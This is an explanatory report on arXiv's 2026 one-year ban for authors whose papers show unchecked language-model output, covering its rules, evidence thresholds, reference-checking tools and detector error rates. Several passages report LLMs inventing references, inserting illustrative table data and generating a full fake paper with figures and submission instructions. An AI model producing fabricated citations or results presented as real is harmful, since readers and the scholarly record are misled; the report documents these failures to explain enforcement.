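# arXiv's one-year ban for papers with unchecked AI errors: rules and enforcement

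## arXiv, its moderators and the announcement of 14 May 2026

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online repository of preprints, research papers that their authors post publicly before peer review. On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired its computer science section, announced a penalty for unchecked AI output. By this he meant text from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text by predicting it from patterns learned in training, which authors had submitted without verifying it. Authors whose submission proves such a lapse may not submit to arXiv for one year. After the ban, arXiv takes their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

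### A repository without referees

The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991 on a computer under his desk at Los Alamos National Laboratory, when it received about ten papers a month. It now holds more than three million articles and has a staff of nearly 30. Physics Today (2026) called it the "go-to website for preprints in physics", and CERN Courier (2026) described it as the main channel for early papers in mathematics, computer science and other quantitative fields too. Cornell University housed it for about 25 years. On 1 July 2026, seven weeks after Dietterich's announcement, arXiv left Cornell and became an independent nonprofit with its own board of directors. The move was intended to help it raise money more easily and adapt faster.

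In these fields, preprints serve many of the purposes that journal articles serve elsewhere. Colleagues read and cite them within days, while journal referees may take months, or years in mathematics. The date on the arXiv record documents who had a result first, which matters when two groups are pursuing the same one. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, went up on arXiv in June 2017, six months before it was presented at a conference. Job and grant applicants list preprints that are still under journal review. A researcher who cannot post for a year can still publish, but more slowly and not where colleagues look first.

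Papers are also hard to remove from arXiv, which treats them as part of the permanent scholarly record once it has announced them. arXiv may withdraw a paper that violates its policies, but it considers an author's request for removal only if the submitter had no legal right to license the work.

Volunteer moderators, who hold the highest degree in their subject, review each submission before arXiv announces it. They check that the paper is in the right category, has the form of a scholarly article and would interest researchers in the field. They can move it to another category, or decline it because it lacks originality, contains plagiarism or needs heavy revision. Moderation is not peer review, in which a journal or conference asks specialists to assess the argument in detail and usually sends their criticisms to the author. Moderators do not rerun experiments or check proofs line by line,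 and arXiv gives authors no feedback on their papers.

The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), citing a report in *Nature*, said that in October 2026 arXiv had nearly 300 volunteer moderators, who together handled about 1,000 papers a day. Spread evenly, that is more than three papers per person per day, on top of a job. Moderators therefore have to take a great deal on trust, and much of what they can judge quickly is on the surface of a paper, in its prose, tables and reference list, all of which LLMs produce easily.

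arXiv had already tightened entry twice in the preceding months. From October 2025, according to its notice *Attention Authors* (2025), the computer science section considered survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review; The Decoder reported arXiv's complaint that many of the surveys amounted to little more than annotated bibliographies. In January 2026, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported, an institutional email address ceased to be enough for first-time submitters, who now needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Both measures screen whole classes of papers or people in advance, whereas the ban falls on particular authors for something in a particular paper.

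### How a language model invents a reference

The best-known sign of unchecked AI output is the hallucinated reference, an LLM's citation of a work that does not exist. An LLM produces text fragment by fragment, calculating at each step which continuations are probable given everything before them. References have a rigid form, with surnames, a year, a title, a journal and often a DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication), and the training data contain millions of examples. When asked for a source on some topic, the model may output the surnames of people who publish on it, then a title built from the field's stock phrases, then a journal that might plausibly publish such a paper. Each part is likely given the parts before it, but the model does not look up whether the combination exists.

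Language models often get the reference for a widely cited paper right, because it recurs in their training data. On obscure topics they have less to draw on and make up more of the details. Aaron Tay, head of data services at the library of Singapore Management University, describes the typical result as a false record stitched together from real-looking authors, titles, journals and identifiers. A hurried reader will probably not notice, since the names may be familiar and the title sounds right, but anyone who tries to open the paper will discover the error at once. A hallucinated reference therefore misrepresents the literature and, in most cases, indicates that nobody checked it.

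Academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit first search an index of existing papers and tag each record they find. The model then drafts an answer from those records and cites them by tag. In the design Tay describes, an ordinary program with no language model in it compares every tag in the draft with the list of retrieved records. If a tag has no matching record, the system makes the model try again. Once all the tags match, the program inserts the links and bibliographic details itself, so the model never composes a reference from memory.

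Tay tested this on 100 references, 50 from Consensus and 50 from Undermind. An automatic checker confidently matched 93 to real works, 14 of them with small errors such as a wrong year. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but Tay looked them up by hand and found that all were real papers with defective records. Tay calls the test small and informal. Earlier research on these tools is limited but consistent with this result. A 2024 study by Aljamaan and colleagues found essentially no fabricated references from Elicit and SciSpace, in contrast to ChatGPT, Bing and Perplexity.

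The safeguard depends on the accuracy of the index, which may itself contain fake records. It also doesn't catch a real paper cited for a claim it does not support. Such a citation can harm a reader as much as an invented source, and it leaves much less evidence.

### Dietterich and his thread

Dietterich is an emeritus professor at Oregon State University and a pioneer of machine learning. *Thomas G Dietterich*, a profile on the website of the machine-learning podcast TWIML, lists more than 225 refereed publications, a term as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and a role as a moderator of arXiv's machine-learning category.

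arXiv's page *Computer Science archive* listed him in April 2026, the month before the announcement, as chair of the Computer Science Section Editorial Committee, the group of academics that oversees the field. As chair, he could speak with authority about how moderators worked, but according to the same page, the committee's members served as consultants and Cornell ultimately made all of arXiv's policy decisions.

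Reports from October 2026 give Dietterich different titles. The reporter Matthew Gault (2026) called him chair of arXiv's Editorial Advisory Council when quoting his statement on a new limit on submissions. Seventeen days later, 澎湃新闻 still called him head of the computer science section. He could hold both posts, because the section chairs are regular members of the council, which acts as arXiv's editorial board, as the scholarly-communications association UKSG explained when arXiv reorganised in 2023. The astronomer Ralph Wijers chaired the council in January 2026, so Dietterich most likely succeeded him before October. It is uncertain whether Dietterich also remained head of the computer science section.

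Dietterich (2026) made the announcement in a thread of five posts on X, beginning at 19:03 UTC on 14 May. In the first post, he wrote that everyone who signs a paper as an author "takes full responsibility for all its contents", however those contents came about. He attributed this to arXiv's Code of Conduct. The wording closely follows the generative-AI policy on arXiv's moderation page, which dates from early 2023.

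In the second post he wrote that authors are responsible for any inappropriate language, plagiarism, bias, errors, mistakes, incorrect references or misleading content that an AI tool produces and that ends up in the paper. The list is very broad, and hardly any long paper is free of errors. Read on its own, the post could suggest that any AI-generated mistake, however small, puts an author at risk of the ban.

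Dietterich narrowed this considerably in the third post, writing that arXiv had "recently clarified our penalties" and that the penalty depends on "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what the LLM had generated. Given such evidence, he wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Authors are still responsible for every error, but a researcher who checked an AI-drafted derivation and missed a flaw does not meet the threshold for a ban.

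One unchecked error doesn't prove that the rest of a paper is unreliable, since an author may be careless with a bibliography and careful with a proof. But distrusting the whole paper is easier to defend from a moderator's position. A moderator who has a few minutes for a paper and cannot verify its substance depends on the authors having done so, and has just seen proof that they failed to check one part.

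The fourth post states the penalty as a one-year ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept any new submission before it can appear on arXiv. Dietterich gave no end date for this requirement. It may well hurt authors who use arXiv to circulate work ahead of the journals more than the ban itself, because it removes their main reason for posting there.

He closed the thread by giving hallucinated references and meta-comments as examples of incontrovertible evidence. Meta-comments are remarks that the LLM addressed to its user and that the authors left in the paper. He quoted two. One was an offer to make changes to a 200-word summary. The other was a note that the data in a table are only illustrative and that the author should fill in the real numbers from the experiments. The second is much more serious, because it means that the figures in the table do not come from any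 experiment. The stray offer shows that nobody proofread the passage, but its content may be sound.

### How arXiv made the penalty public

In the thread on X, Dietterich presented the penalty as a clarification. He also explained the policy in an interview with *Nature*. In July 2026, CERN Courier likewise described the rule as enforcement of long-held arXiv policies, following internal discussions about how to apply them consistently to AI-generated content. The opening post had more than 620,000 views within days, probably more than an amended help page would have drawn.

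Authors who wanted the exact terms had to piece them together from short posts and press interviews. Tay pointed out that the policy had appeared in a thread on X and not on a formal page of arXiv's site, though he advised researchers to treat it as real, given the interview. By July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, was also describing the suspension to CERN Courier, so it was clearly more than one officer's view.

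Some press coverage made the rule sound broader than it was. 404 Media opened its report by saying that arXiv would ban authors who "submit obviously AI-generated work", although it later quoted Dietterich's actual threshold. The thread does not forbid the use of AI. In its written policy, arXiv asks authors to report any significant use of text-generating AI and bars them from naming such a tool as an author. Boboris (2026) restated in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, on arXiv's blog, that authors may use AI as a tool to support their research. Gault quoted the conditions from the same post, which are that authors disclose the use and that the work meets arXiv's scholarly standards. An author could have an LLM draft most of a paper and avoid the ban by disclosing this and checking every line and reference, while someone who wrote the whole text by hand but pasted in a chatbot's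 bibliography unread could be banned for a year.

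## What authors are responsible for under arXiv's written rules

Both of these authors fall under arXiv's generative-AI policy of early 2023. arXiv published it about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when researchers were asking whether they could name the chatbot as an author. The policy has three clauses, on reporting, responsibility and authorship.

Authors already had to report any significant use of sophisticated tools, such as instruments and software, and the reporting clause extends this duty to text-generating AI. arXiv reasons that readers need to know which tools authors used in order to evaluate the work. It does not define "significant" and leaves how to report such use to each subject's standards for describing methods. A mathematician who had an LLM find the key step of a proof would clearly have to report it, but it is much less clear whether a physicist must report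 that an LLM polished the English of an introduction. The duty may already affect many papers. In the comments on a post by the physics blogger 4gravitons (2026), Minas Karamanis wrote that many acquaintances have the coding agent Claude Code write their papers directly.

The responsibility clause makes each author responsible for the whole paper, so an author can't excuse an error by blaming the AI model or the colleague who used it. arXiv worded the clause as a reminder, and it also applies to papers written without AI.

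The authorship clause bars listing an AI tool as an author and refers authors back to the reporting duty. Research and Innovation Portsmouth, a University of Portsmouth site that reproduced the early policy, also reported arXiv's reasoning that a computer program cannot take responsibility for a paper or agree to arXiv's terms and conditions.

### The listed faults and arXiv's ordinary remedies

The responsibility clause also lists the kinds of faulty AI output that authors are responsible for. The list is the same as in the Portsmouth copy, except that arXiv later added bias. Dietterich repeated the list in his thread. arXiv can act against most of these faults without the ban.

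| Fault | Example | What arXiv can do without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate language | An AI-drafted discussion section mocks a rival group | Decline the paper, because arXiv expects a professional and sufficiently neutral tone |
| Plagiarism | An LLM reproduces a paragraph from a published article and the authors present it as their own | Decline the paper, or withdraw it if it is already public |
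| Bias | A summary of medical research covers only studies of men and presents the results as true of everyone | Decline a serious case as misrepresentation; no ground for declining a paper mentions bias by name |
| Errors and mistakes | A derivation loses a minus sign | Decline the paper if it needs significant revision; otherwise leave the correction to the authors |
| Incorrect references | A citation has the wrong year, or the cited paper does not support the claim | Decline the paper, because arXiv expects carefully prepared references |
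| Misleading content | An abstract presents a method as generally reliable, although the authors tried it on one data set | Decline the paper for serious misrepresentation, or withdraw it if it is already public |

arXiv has much more freedom before it announces a paper than afterwards. The grounds for declining a submission on its moderation page are only examples, and it reserves the right to decline anything. It also warns authors whose work it has declined or delayed to expect closer scrutiny next time. Once a paper is public, arXiv's options are to withdraw it or to note the concern in the comments field of its record.

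Ordinary errors have the mildest consequences. Moderators do not referee papers, so a reader is often the first to notice a mistake, and the authors can then post a corrected version. After the fifth version, arXiv limits replacements to one a week.

None of these remedies depends on whether a paper used AI. Nature reported that Valeri Kremnev, co-founder of the Berlin AI startup sci2sci, supported the ban but asked on social media why arXiv was singling out AI hallucinations when it could fight low-quality work in general. arXiv's written rules already let it turn away careless papers whatever their origin, though the ban is specific to LLM output.

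### Why a harmless leftover can cost more than a false theorem

Authors are responsible for every fault in the table, but the ban depends on proof that they did not check, regardless of how much the fault damages the paper.

Suppose two mathematicians ask an LLM to prove a lemma. They work through every line of its two-page proof and rewrite it in their own notation, but both miss a step that divides by a quantity that can be zero. The lemma turns out to be false, and the main theorem of their paper depends on it. They are fully responsible for the error and ought to correct or withdraw the paper. But they do not face the ban, because nothing in the paper shows that they failed to check the proof. Mathematicians sometimes miss this kind of error even when they look for it.

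Suppose a colleague proves a correct theorem by hand and has a chatbot tidy the introduction, but the posted version includes the chatbot's question about whether to shorten a paragraph. The paper can lead to a ban even though the mathematics is unaffected, because anyone who had read that paragraph would have deleted the question.

The ban would be backwards as a penalty for harm to the literature, but it makes more sense as a penalty for negligence. Dietterich defended it on that basis to Nature, asking what else such authors leave unchecked if they miss such simple things. The criterion still lets some negligent authors escape. If the two mathematicians had pasted in the LLM's proof without reading it, their paper might look much the same, and arXiv would have no evidence against them.

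Sigurðsson, the scientific director, worded the threshold differently, telling CERN Courier that suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Taken literally, that concerns where the content came from, not whether anyone checked it, so it might cover the false lemma. But the article gives the same examples as Dietterich, so the two men probably had the same threshold in mind.

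Nature distinguished the list of faults from the trigger for a ban, but some other press reports confused them. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), arXiv would ban authors on incontrovertible evidence that a submission contains any of the listed faults in text written by an LLM. On that reading, the two mathematicians would face a ban as soon as someone showed that the faulty step came from an LLM. The article later quotes Dietterich's actual criterion without pointing out the difference. The German technology site heise also presented every fault on the list as a punishable violation, though it also reported that irrefutable evidence was needed.

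The confusion affects the argument over whether arXiv can enforce the ban. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that he had doubts about policing falsified, plagiarised and nonsensical papers at arXiv's scale. To enforce the ban, arXiv does not have to find every such paper, because plagiarism leads to a ban only if the submission also contains proof that the authors left AI output unchecked. Richardson's doubts about the sheer number of hallucinated references still apply.

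Researchers also disagreed about how broadly the rule applied. Karamanis feared that arXiv would enforce a vague standard selectively, putting junior researchers and non-native English speakers at a disadvantage. 4gravitons also expected uneven enforcement, but thought it fairly clear from Dietterich's posts that arXiv would police only blatant AI leftovers, not style. The blogger luispedro complained that arXiv alternated between calling the rule a general principle and confining it to the most egregious cases. Both descriptions are accurate, because authors have a general responsibility for their papers but the ban is reserved for egregious cases.

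### Where arXiv has written this down

Dietterich attributed the responsibility sentence to arXiv's Code of Conduct, which describes how authors, readers, moderators and staff should behave. In December 2025, the Code did not contain that sentence or mention AI. Its closest passage set out a general duty to represent one's work honestly, be accountable for one's decisions and follow arXiv's policies.

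arXiv may have amended the Code between December and May. More likely, Dietterich was using its name loosely for the moderation page, whose wording his posts follow. When Boboris wrote about the permitted uses of AI in October 2026, she linked to that page.

The generative-AI policy makes authors responsible but includes no penalty. The Code of Conduct requires everyone in arXiv's community to follow arXiv's policies, and a breach can bring a warning or suspension. An author who disregards the generative-AI policy so also breaches the Code. Dietterich made the same connection on X. When a user complained about arXiv's response to a report of a paper with hallucinated references, Dietterich asked whether the user had filed a Code of Conduct complaint.

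In 2024, the Code allowed for suspension but did not specify how long it would last, though it linked to a separate page on enforcement. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had already been penalising breaches of the Code, but until recently had no standardised sanctions for inappropriate use of generative AI.

In November 2026, six months after the announcement, arXiv's moderation page still did not include the one-year ban. The page did include the submission cap that took effect on 1 October, so arXiv had updated it since the announcement. None of the ten posts on arXiv's blog between 9 July and 21 October was about the ban.

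arXiv has had good reason to revise the Code too. The contacts listed in December 2025 included Ralph Wijers, who has since died, and two offices at Cornell, which no longer houses arXiv. A revision would be an obvious place to state the penalty. Without a published term, an author whom arXiv suspended for two years would have only Dietterich's posts and some press interviews to cite in protest.

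### Whether the ban covers every field

The penalty appears to apply in every field, although Dietterich was speaking as chair of computer science, which left some doubt. He addressed arXiv's authors in general and described the penalty as a ban from arXiv, not from one section. The generative-AI policy is on a page for all submitters and exempts no subject. The rules in force since 1 July 2026 require all users to abide by the Code and task the Editorial Advisory Council with making moderation standards as uniform as possible across fields.

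The best evidence that the ban extends beyond computer science comes from Sigurðsson, whose job covers the whole repository. He explained to CERN Courier how arXiv would treat an offending paper from a team of thousands. Teams that large are typical of the big particle-physics experiments and very rare in computer science. He did not say outright that the ban applies in every field, but his answer would make little sense if the ban covered only computer science.

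arXiv has made rules for a single field before, such as its 2025 restriction on survey articles and position papers in computer science, where, as 404 Media reported, AI-generated submissions had become an onslaught. heise understood the peer-review condition as an extension to all subjects of something arXiv already demanded of computer scientists. The site is probably right that the condition applies everywhere, but it overstated the earlier rule, which never covered ordinary research papers.

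Computer scientists will probably receive most of the bans. Their section receives around half of all arXiv submissions, and Dietterich told Nature that low-quality AI content is most prevalent there. He called computer scientists both early adopters and "the earlier abusers" of LLMs.

### An old duty with a new penalty

Some people outside arXiv saw the ban as more than a clarification. FlowingData (2026), a site about statistics and data visualisation, called Dietterich's thread an update. luispedro objected that arXiv had presented a sweeping change as a clarification.

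The responsibility clause was already more than three years old when Dietterich wrote his thread, and the Code is older. arXiv drafted the Code over six months and introduced it in *Announcing our Code of Conduct* (2019), which the French library news service LaLIST carried that August. Anna Abalkina, a research-integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban because it adds enforcement. "We have a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms," she told Times Higher Education.

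luispedro has a better case about the penalty, and particularly about the peer-review condition, which he thinks contradicts the whole concept of a preprint. arXiv's moderation page does provide for something similar: in some cases arXiv may require authors to establish a conventional publication record and submit only work that journals have published. But the page leaves that to arXiv's judgement in the individual case. Dietterich announced the condition as the regular sequel to a ban, which itself has a fixed length and can follow a first offence. Authors had been responsible for their chatbots' references since 2023, but until May 2026 they had no way of knowing that a single invented one could cost them a year.

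## What counts as incontrovertible evidence

An invented reference can lead to the ban because arXiv counts it as incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check what an LLM had generated. Dietterich gave examples of such evidence but did not define it. In practice, "incontrovertible" probably means that unchecked AI output is the only plausible explanation for something in the submission. A literal reading would exclude almost all evidence, because authors can dispute nearly any finding and will sometimes be right.

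### From a leftover trace to distrust of the whole paper

Dietterich argues that a moderator who finds a trace of an LLM in a paper, such as a chatbot's question to its user, can infer that an LLM produced the passage and that nobody checked it, since anyone who had would have removed the trace. arXiv therefore concludes that it cannot trust anything else in the paper.

The ban requires both that a leftover came from an LLM and that nobody checked it, and a leftover can show one without the other. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 fabricated references that the AI-detection company GPTZero had found in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One reference lists its author as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and includes a note that the web address or arXiv number is still to come. Ansari attributes this to an LLM that failed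 to fill in a template. But a researcher in a hurry might type the same placeholders and forget to replace them, so the entry proves that nobody proofread the reference list but not that an LLM wrote the entry.

People disagree most about whether one unchecked passage discredits the whole paper. After GPTZero published its findings, the NeurIPS board stated that incorrect references did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might, for example, have given an LLM a partial description of a real work and asked for a formatted reference. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica (2026) replied that conferences should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result, because authors cite earlier work as evidence for their claims. She argued that machine-learning researchers know what LLMs get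 wrong, so those who don't check have mostly decided that getting the facts right is not a priority.

Her comparison fits some references better than others. If a proof relies on a lemma from a cited work that does not exist, the proof has a gap. Many references are not essential to the argument. A reader of her post mentioned medical papers that cite a study of disease burden to explain why diseases are bad, and deleting that reference would change nothing. Two research ethicists, Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, would classify non-existent citations in reviews and bibliometric studies as research misconduct if the references are the data behind the findings, according to *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in Nature (Naddaf and Quill, 2026).

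There is some evidence that papers with bad references are more likely to have other faults. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected and estimated that hallucinated references were 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted papers. Moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, so they presumably rejected most of these papers for other reasons. The figure may overstate the link, though, because arXiv's automated screening looks for unusual bibliographies, and moderators may have rejected some of the papers partly for their references.

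Zhao and colleagues also found that the growth came mostly from papers with a few untraceable references among many genuine ones. In these papers, the genuine references favoured prominent, productive authors just as the fabricated ones did, which suggests that an LLM had picked some of the genuine ones too. A single fake reference may therefore mean that the authors left much of their literature search to an LLM, but it reveals little about their experiments or proofs.

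Springer Nature sees both kinds of case. Chris Graf, its research-integrity director, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had documented how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and shown that the rest of the paper was reliable. Springer Nature then corrects the paper. More often, he said, such references reflect broader problems with the content. The evidence supports Dietterich's statement that arXiv "can't trust" the paper, but not the stronger claim that its results are wrong.

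### What each of arXiv's examples proves

A hallucinated reference proves that nobody looked the work up after an LLM last edited the reference list, but someone may have checked the list before then. A friend of Jessica's gave an LLM a set of complete, correct references just before a deadline and asked it only to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper that listed the friend as a co-author with some renowned researchers. The error would probably still meet arXiv's threshold, because the reformatted list was LLM output and nobody read it before submission. But it would be a poor reason to distrust the rest of the paper.

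Authors may also believe they have checked their references. Brett Duane, co-author of a paper in the *International Dental Journal*, told Naddaf and Quill that his team had independently reviewed and verified the references ChatGPT suggested. One reference was still a garbled version of a preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. It listed *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. Duane said the error had slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected it. A moderator who saw only the paper could not tell this kind of accident from a bibliography that nobody had checked.

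In some fields, it is hard to cite a nonexistent work by accident without using an LLM. The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons, for example, copies nearly every reference from INSPIRE, a database that supplies ready-made entries for papers in his old field. An invented title is therefore stronger evidence of LLM use there than in a field where people type references by hand. People can also invent references deliberately, and Ansari points out that a fabricated citation does not reveal its author's intent. But an author who used that defense against a charge of carelessness would be admitting fraud.

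Meta-comments, such as a chatbot's offer to revise a 200-word summary, are better evidence than false references because nobody writes them in their own paper. An author can also notice a meta-comment just by reading the paper, but has to look up a reference to discover that it is false. Liang (2025) mentions two similar traces in scientific manuscripts: the phrase "regenerate response", which authors copied from the chatbot's interface along with the text, and the disclaimer "as an artificial intelligence (AI) language model".

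Context can make any of these phrases harmless. Computer scientists who study chatbots quote their output in papers, so a moderator has to check whether the remark is quoted or part of the authors' own text. Dietterich's posts also don't settle what happens when the remark is in the comments of a LaTeX file. LaTeX is the document-writing language that most arXiv authors use, and its comments are part of the submission but don't appear in the finished PDF.

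A leftover instruction to insert real numbers suggests that the results may be invented, as well as poorly proofread. Chatbots readily supply such placeholder material. Data & Society, a research institute, describes how Ginsparg's son asked an LLM how to publicise a new theory of the universe. It produced an abstract, then a complete paper with figures and references, and then instructions for submitting to arXiv. The most charitable explanation for a leftover instruction is that the authors added their own results and overlooked the note beside them. They could use their raw data to show that they didn't invent the results, but they would still have left AI output unread.

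### Four kinds of faulty reference

Errors in a reference list range from a wrong page number to a work that does not exist. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) ranks them by how hard they are to detect. Non-existent works are the easiest, real works with corrupted details are harder, and real works that do not support the claim are the hardest. A false reference copied from another paper needs separate treatment because it looks the same as a new hallucination, but the author may have copied it without using an LLM.

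| Fault | Example | What it shows | Is it incontrovertible evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real engineering journal | Nobody looked up the reference | Yes, once the moderator has ruled out innocent sources |
| The work exists but the details are wrong | The right title with the wrong conference and some wrong authors | Someone, or some software, garbled the entry | Not for a wrong year or page; arXiv has not ruled on badly garbled entries |
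| The work exists but does not support the claim | A survey of nurses as evidence about surgeons | The authors misread the work, or never read it | Not without other evidence |
| The authors copied a false reference from another paper | The same non-existent work in two unrelated bibliographies | Nobody opened the work, but the error may not come from the authors' own LLM | arXiv has not ruled on it |

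Garbled references are the hardest to classify. Dietterich listed "incorrect references" among the faults that authors are responsible for and "hallucinated references" among the grounds for a ban, but did not say how to distinguish them. Jessica offers a usable test that counts a reference as hallucinated if the average reader cannot work out in reasonable time which work it refers to.

Jessica's test and Ansari's classification give different results. One reference that GPTZero found has the correct title of a paper on reasoning in language models, but omits two of its authors, adds someone who did not write it and names the wrong conference. Ansari counts it among the 100 fabricated references, as one of 27 that blend real and false details. By Jessica's test it is only a bad reference, because anyone who searched for the title would find the paper at once. Another of the 27 lists nine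 power engineers who did publish together in 2020, but under a different title and in a different volume. A specialist might recognise the intended paper, but most readers would not. arXiv could reasonably impose a ban for the second reference but not for the first.

Databases can also introduce citation errors. In *A hallucinated NeurIPS citation propagated into OpenReview and Google Scholar*, Roth (2026) describes coming across a citation in May 2026 of a paper at NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet decided what to accept. He took it for an obvious hallucination until he found the same false detail in the ready-made citation entries from Google Scholar and from OpenReview, a site that conferences use to manage peer review. An author who copied either entry would have made the error without using an LLM.

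Ansari's collection also includes a probable case of copying. One NeurIPS paper cites a non-existent work on depth estimation, and an earlier arXiv preprint on endoscopy contained exactly the same false reference until its authors corrected it. Ansari infers that an LLM learned the reference from the preprint and reproduced it. But a person could have copied it, as researchers often did from one another's bibliographies before LLMs existed. Dietterich's criterion is that the authors "did not check the results of LLM generation", and he did not specify whether they must have used the LLM themselves. It would be harsh to ban someone for another team's hallucination, though they would have found the error by trying to open the cited work.

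### How to establish that a work does not exist

The quickest check is to open the DOI or other identifier and compare what comes up with the reference. A dead link does not show that the work is imaginary, because LLMs also make mistakes when citing real works. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews; 45% of the references to real works contained errors, often in the DOI. LLMs also sometimes attach a valid identifier to an invented title, and someone who clicked the link and saw a paper might look no further. Ansari found this mismatch in 33 of the 100 references, and in four of them it was the most conspicuous fault.

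The next check is to search for the title in several indexes, such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar, allowing for misspellings, translations and titles that changed between preprint and journal. Google Scholar needs particular care because it creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. A hallucinated reference can therefore get its own entry, and Zhao and colleagues found that such entries were increasing. When they could find no record of the work itself, they accepted these entries as evidence only if the work turned up at least three times. That threshold is sensible for a cautious estimate over millions of references, but it is too lenient for a single case, since a fake that three papers have copied would pass.

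The journal's archive is often enough to establish whether an article exists. The Smith and Doe article was supposed to be on pages 5600 to 5612 of volume 32, but the volume contains no such article. A journal's table of contents should list everything it published, whereas an article may be missing from an index only because the index is incomplete.

Nature's reporters checked by hand the 100 publications that software had ranked as the most suspicious of more than 4,000. In 65, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine. The reporters could not decide about the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English or had mismatched details that looked like ordinary human error.

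In cases like these, the authors are the best people to ask. Someone who has used an obscure article can usually send a copy or say where it is. The same is true of unpublished manuscripts, which scientists legitimately cite but which may not be indexed. If the authors cannot produce the work and the journal has no trace of it, little doubt remains. Their answer may also reveal that they copied the reference from a faulty database, which a search for the work would not show.

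### Why an automatic flag is not proof

Software can do the first of these checks in seconds, but its warnings can fall well short of proof. Tay tested his checker, Scholar Sidekick, on 100 references from two academic search tools. It looks up a reference's identifier in official registries and compares the title, first author, year and journal. The most common reason for a flag was that the same study had different titles in different versions. Some records had no DOI, so the checker could match them only by title, and others had the wrong first author or year. One title was missing a word, so "Cite Unseen" appeared as "Unseen".

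A false-flag rate of 7% sounds tolerable until one applies it to a whole bibliography. Suppose a paper has 40 references, all sound, and the checker wrongly flags each with a probability of 7%, independently of the others. The probability that it flags none is 0.93 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 5%. The probability of at least one flag is therefore

1 − 0.93^40 ≈ 0.95.

The average blameless paper would have 2.8 flags. If arXiv banned authors based on a flag alone, it would ban nearly everyone with a normal-length bibliography.

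The exact figure is uncertain because Tay's sample was small and he took his references from search tools, not from researchers' papers. At half his rate, the chance of at least one false flag would still be 76%. Flags are also not independent. An author who cites many Russian journals, or who exports every reference from one faulty database, will get many flags, while others will get none. This clustering lowers the share of innocent papers with at least one flag, but it also makes several flags in one paper weaker evidence than they seem.

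A far larger sample supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues searched for cited titles in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and initially found no match for 4.9%. The figure fell to 1.54% after they excluded news articles and other non-academic sources and corrected titles their software had misread, but before they checked Google Scholar. Even at that rate, a paper with 40 references has about a 46% chance of at least one failed match. The researchers do not call any individual reference hallucinated, even if it fails all their checks. Unmatched references existed before LLMs, so they count only the increase since ChatGPT appeared.

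Most flags will be false because fake references are rare. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of arXiv references in August 2025 were hallucinated. At that rate, 10,000 references would include 39 fakes. A checker with Tay's error rate would wrongly flag about 700 of the real ones, so even if it caught every fake, only about one flag in 19 would be correct.

LLMs can also check references. In a pilot by Ali and Elawady, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten non-existent works planted among 100 references. Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. Ali and Elawady did not report how many of the 80 untouched references the models wrongly flagged, the figure that matters most for a penalty. They recommend that a person review every flagged reference, with no automatic rejections, because indexes have gaps.

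### Detectors, plagiarism and ordinary mistakes

An AI-text detector uses a passage's style to estimate how likely it is that an LLM wrote or revised it. Even a perfect detector would not supply the evidence arXiv requires, because an AI-drafted paper that its authors checked line by line could get the same score as one its authors never read. At most, the score might show that the authors failed to report significant AI use, which is a different breach.

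Real detectors also make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues, who ran one called Pangram on 127,182 arXiv abstracts, describe text-based detection as "inherently imperfect" and repeated their analysis with a second method. Because human prose resembles LLM output more in some subfields than in others, they also measured how papers from before ChatGPT scored in each subfield and subtracted that baseline. This correction works for averages, but it can't help an individual whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, as may be true of some of the non-native English speakers Karamanis worried about.

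Error rates differ between detectors and kinds of text, but at arXiv's scale even a very low rate would matter. arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, according to Times Higher Education. If all of them were human work, a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would flag about 30 that month, and one that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would flag about 300. Those numbers would be far too high if each flag meant a year's ban, but they are acceptable if a flag only prompts someone to read the paper, which is how Dietterich says arXiv uses its detector.

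Detectors are more useful for measuring trends, because a few errors in either direction hardly affect an estimated total. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used two detection methods to compare review articles with other papers on arXiv. LLM-generated text was more prevalent in the reviews, but because reviews are a minority, the estimated number of LLM-generated papers was almost six times higher among non-review papers.

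Authors can also edit out the signs of AI use. In arXiv abstracts, "delve", a word that ChatGPT overused, became much rarer soon after researchers drew attention to it in early 2024, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept becoming more common. Some authors evidently select or revise the model's output. A careless author can delete a telltale word as easily as a careful one, so the absence of such words doesn't prove that anyone checked the paper either.

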